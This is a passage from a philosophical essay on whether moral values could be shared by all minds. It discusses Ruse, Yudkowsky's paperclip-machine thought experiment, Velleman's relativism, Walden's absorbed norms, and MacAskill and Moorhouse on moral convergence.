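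The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson observe in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* that philosophers typically treat ethical premises, like mathematical ones, as truths that don't depend on human evolution. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, argues that this is a mistake. He thinks we have a moral sense because it helped our ancestors to cooperate. *Kin selection* favours animals that help their relatives, who share many of their genes. *Reciprocal altruism* favours helping others who are likely to help in return. Working out the likely return on every good deed would take too long, so we evolved to feel that we simply ought to help. Ruse calls objective morality "a kind of collective illusion".

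A realist could reply that natural selection also gave us eyes, and this doesn't make trees unreal. Ruse once gave this reply, but he now has two answers to it. The first is that evolution could have given us quite different moral beliefs. For the second, he compares two universes that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. People evolve in both and believe that they should love their neighbours. The objective morality makes no difference to what anyone believes, so Ruse calls it redundant, and he thinks that an objective morality could not be redundant.

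But the second universe may not be possible. If needless cruelty is wrong, it is presumably wrong in every universe where it occurs, just as 2 + 2 is 4 in every universe. Then we can't remove the wrongness and leave the cruelty as it was. The comparison also shows at most that moral truths don't cause our moral beliefs, and many realists never thought they did.

The first answer is more troubling for realists. Ruse says we evolved to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because those who believed otherwise left fewer descendants. But they surely left fewer because 2 + 2 does equal 4. Someone who saw two lions enter a cave, then two more, and thought it was safe to go in once three had left would have been in danger from the fourth. A belief that we ought to help our neighbours, on the other hand, could have helped our ancestors to cooperate whether or not it was true. So realists have to explain how we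 could know moral truths, which was also the point of Street's lottery comparison. This problem is serious, but it would be just as serious if every possible mind agreed with us.

### Authority over someone who can't be persuaded

Moral rationalists, as Walden defines them, think that everyone has moral reasons whatever they value, and that these reasons override those based on personal interests. Some rationalists add that a requirement has no authority over an agent if no reason could bring that agent to accept it. Suppose we tell Caligula to stop, and everything we say leaves him indifferent, though he has made no mistake of fact or logic. We can still lock him up, but on this view we have not given him a reason to stop.

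Rationalists of this kind think a moral requirement applies only to those it gives a reason to act. They therefore have a strong motive to look for agreement among minds, as in Smith's early requirement that the desires of ideal reasoners converge. But even they need to claim only that every agent would accept morality after reasoning well, which is a version of the reflective claim. They don't need every being to accept it already, because a requirement can have authority over someone who has never thought about it or is too angry to listen.

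A realist may find this too lenient. On this view, Caligula would have to stop if he had a little sympathy for his victims, but because he has none, he has no moral obligations. The rationalist can borrow Street's reply that we may still condemn and stop him. The disagreement is largely about what a reason is. The servant's pain may be a reason for Caligula to stop if a reason is any fact that counts in favour of an act, but not if a reason has to be something that could guide the agent who has it.

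### Yudkowsky on the word "right"

Yudkowsky, who proposed the mind with a trapdoor, still thinks that some things are right. He thinks "right" names the fixed standard that humans use when they ask what they should do, much as "prime" names a fixed property of numbers. Other minds need not care about this standard, which includes concerns such as happiness and fairness, and the arguments that would change our minds about them.

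Suppose three people find a pie and one of them insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky thinks it is still fair to give each of them a third, because what is fair doesn't depend on everyone agreeing that it is. Similarly, a machine that wanted only to make paperclips need not disagree with us about what is right. It could know that turning people into paperclips is wrong and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about what is right.

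Since the standard is fixed, changing what people want doesn't change what is right. If a pill made everyone love cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong. This resembles the repair to Lewis's theory that fixes "we" as the people we actually are. A fixed standard lets "needless cruelty is wrong" be true no matter who considers it, but it doesn't give Caligula or the machine a reason to care.

The machine could also have its own word, say "clipright", for whatever leads to the most paperclips. The claim that kindness is not clipright would then be true no matter who considered it. Yudkowsky can accept this and say that we should still do what is right, because "should" refers to our standard, not the machine's. That is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that morality had a special place among all possible standards.

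Humans may not all use the same standard. If yours differs slightly from mine, we may disagree about whether a lie is right without either of us being mistaken. Yudkowsky hopes that many such disagreements would disappear if we knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but he admits that they might not.

### Velleman on weight and directions

In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the philosopher David Velleman observes that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown any one set of norms to be universally valid. He accepts that this doesn't prove there is no universal morality. But he thinks that if there were none, many moralities could still be valid, each in its own community.

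Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". The same person can be tall for one population and short for another, and asking whether someone is tall makes no sense without such a comparison. If "wrong" works like this, two communities that disagree about a practice may both be right, each about what is wrong for its own members. But "this is wrong for the Kikuyu" sounds like a report of a custom rather than guidance about what to do.

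Velleman responds by comparing moral remarks to directions. If you are walking south down Fifth Avenue, "straight ahead" will get you to Washington Square. "Straight ahead for someone walking south down Fifth Avenue" won't help unless you know that you are walking that way. Similarly, when one member of a community tells another "that's wrong", the remark can guide action, even though a fact about their community makes it true.

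Velleman's main comparison is between reasons and weight. A rock is heavy on Earth because gravity pulls it down, and "down" is the direction in which gravity pulls. In outer space the rock has no weight and no direction is down. Velleman suggests that facts likewise have weight as reasons only where some force gives them weight and determines what they favour. He thinks the force is our drive to live among other people. To do this we have to understand each other quickly, so members of a community come to feel and act in broadly similar ways. People in Greenwich Village admire scholars, so the fact that someone is a widely cited scholar is a reason to admire her there, though it may not be elsewhere. Velleman thinks that asking which community's reasons are the real ones is like asking how heavy a rock is without specifying a frame of reference.

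A realist could reply that a rock's mass is the same everywhere and helps to explain its weight in each place. Perhaps the badness of pain is like mass. Velleman might answer that mass alone doesn't determine which way the rock will fall, and that a reason has to guide someone. But something constant could still help to explain the local reasons.

The view also has uncomfortable results. One of Velleman's examples is female genital cutting, which he calls female circumcision. He says Westerners can't tell a Kikuyu mother that she has a reason not to have it done to her daughter unless they can find that reason in the Kikuyu way of life. He thinks we can reasonably hope to find one by talking to her, but allows that we may not.

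Velleman takes from Street a distinction between *universal* norms, which hold independently of any perspective, and *ubiquitous* norms, which hold separately within every perspective. For example, every society may have a taboo on incest even if no law above all societies forbids it. He thinks some norms of interpretation, such as making ourselves understandable to others, are necessarily ubiquitous because no community could do without them. But he denies that there are any universal norms, or that any moral norms are necessarily ubiquitous.

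In these terms, the universal criterion requires something like necessary ubiquity. Even if every possible being held a value, each would hold it from its own point of view, and there might be no standard above them all. In that case, the value would meet the criterion but would not be universal in Velleman's sense.

Velleman does expect the moralities of different communities to resemble one another. If two people in a rowing boat have one oar each, they will go round in circles unless they do equal work, so they tend to settle on an effort that suits them both. On a tandem bicycle, by contrast, each is tempted to let the other do the pedalling. He thinks shared ways of life develop much as the rowers' agreement does, so they tend to favour mutual benefit and will all be recognisably moral, although some may be appalling. That may be too hopeful, since people can also be forced to work together,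 as slaves were when they rowed ships.

The argument covers only beings that need company. Nothing would count as a reason for the conscious hunter that has always lived alone, unless the hunter qualifies as a community of one.

### Norms for a kind of reasoner

Street looks for the source of our reasons in each person's particular values, and Korsgaard in practical reason itself. Walden thinks that some of our reasons come from something in between, and compares it to grammar. Every language has to meet certain conditions, and every speaker has particular aims, such as asking for a cup of tea. English grammar falls between the two. It could have been different, but English speakers can't change it at will, and it shapes whatever they say.

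Walden thinks our bodies and the social rules we absorb shape our practical reasoning in a similar way. Suppose Igor wants a cup of tea on his way to an appointment and finds a long queue at the café. He could push in and still be on time, but he has learned to queue so thoroughly that he never considers it. Walden thinks Igor therefore faces a real conflict between the tea and the appointment, even if he sees no value in queues and doesn't mind what people think of him. Igor also has reasons that a reasoner without a body would lack, such as a reason to move his body to a certain place if he wants to see Manet's *Olympia* up close.

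Some of the rules we absorb are moral. A person who learned early not to steal may never consider taking a stranger's wallet, and Walden thinks this person has no reason to take it. So morality can sometimes limit our reasons without depending on what we value, which Street's theory can't easily explain. Walden doesn't claim that these rules hold for all rational beings, and admits that they don't always hold even for us. Professional burglars, for example, can train themselves to ignore them.

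This helps explain why morality seems less optional than a hobby. But it isn't clear that the rules we absorb give us reasons and not just habits. On Walden's view, if someone insults a man who grew up in a culture of honour, the man usually has a reason to challenge him to a duel. One could say instead that he has every reason not to fight, and that his upbringing prevents him from seeing this. Following the philosopher Kurt Baier, Walden thinks a society has a morality, and not just customs, only if it questions its rules and tends to change those that fail its tests. Such questioning might end duelling, but Walden expects moralities to keep varying between communities.

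### Smaller domains

We could also keep the idea of a shared value but apply it to fewer minds. Removing beings from a domain can add shared values but can't take any away (see the first section).

The most obvious smaller domain is human beings. Velleman thinks that human nature gives us some attitudes we can't help sharing, including an aversion to pain and separation, an interest in human faces, and an initial dislike of snakes, spiders and the dark. This is a good deal of content, although "all humans" may have to mean "nearly all", since Jo Cameron feels no physical pain. But agreement among humans gives us nothing to appeal to if we meet a cruel species from elsewhere. Ruse accepts that morality may hold only for humans, or for species like us. He compares it to the rules of baseball, which players must follow even though nobody thinks the game exists apart from human beings. Unlike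 baseball, which we invented, morality came to us from our evolutionary past.

A larger domain would include all the minds that evolution is likely to produce. Ruse raised the question of their morality in the title of an essay on extraterrestrial life, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985). In *Evolution and Morality*, he suggests that if we had evolved differently, we might have felt morally obliged to eat our children or one another's faeces. He points out that some higher animals do such things. He also thinks that evolution could produce social beings whose highest moral principle was hatred. They would cooperate most of the time, but only because each knew that the others wanted to harm it.

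Still, kin selection and reciprocal altruism could operate in many social species on other planets, so many evolved minds might be disposed to help their relatives and return favours. That is less than humans share but more than we could expect from every possible mind. Some of this disposition would be self-directed, since each being would favour its own relatives. Even Ruse's haters would return favours, so these species might share a pattern of behaviour rather than a value. This domain also leaves out minds that evolution did not produce, such as Yudkowsky's paperclip machine.

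The remaining option is to claim that most possible minds share a value, which no single counterexample could refute. But defining "most" requires a way of weighting minds, and we found no neutral one. Most minds could also hold each value in a set without most minds holding the whole set. If 90% of minds hold each of ten values, and the values are statistically independent, only about 35% hold all ten. And it is hard to see why a mind in the minority should change its values because most possible minds disagree.

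### Would reflective people agree?

People might not agree even after a great deal of thought. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would come to share the right values, even in reasonably good conditions. The agreement they have in mind is demanding, because people would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to bring about whatever is good, not just particular things that happen to be good.

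Most people value health, wealth and autonomy. But these are useful for many purposes, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. People who care only about pleasure and people who care only about satisfying preferences can both support curing diseases. With much better technology, the first group might try to create undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any preferences, and the second group might think this a poor life.

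MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare us to walkers who set out from the same place and must still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

This comparison assumes that reflection is like crossing a plain. If it is more like walking down into a valley, people could start far apart and meet at the bottom. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, since there would then be a correct view to find. But that view might be so alien that few people would want to act on it. If moral beliefs motivate us by themselves, people might avoid learning a truth that would require them to give up a lot. If they don't,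 people might learn the truth and ignore it, as many of us ignore our belief that we ought to give more to charity.

If realism is false, they see no reason to expect everyone's reflection to lead to the same place. People could differ about how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far they would move from their present views. Even two people who came to want as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do now.

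Past moral progress doesn't reassure MacAskill and Moorhouse much either. If we think our values are better than those of people two centuries ago, we are judging by our own values. Some improvements also happened because the victims campaigned for them, and victims such as chickens can't campaign.

These are good reasons to doubt that reflective people would agree about everything. But MacAskill and Moorhouse need very close agreement, because they think even small moral disagreements could lead one side to lose most of what it values. Two people who disagree about the best kind of happiness can still agree that Caligula should stop whipping the servant. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people who never agree could gain a great deal by trading. If one group wanted a familiar sort of utopia and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second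 could have every other galaxy within reach.
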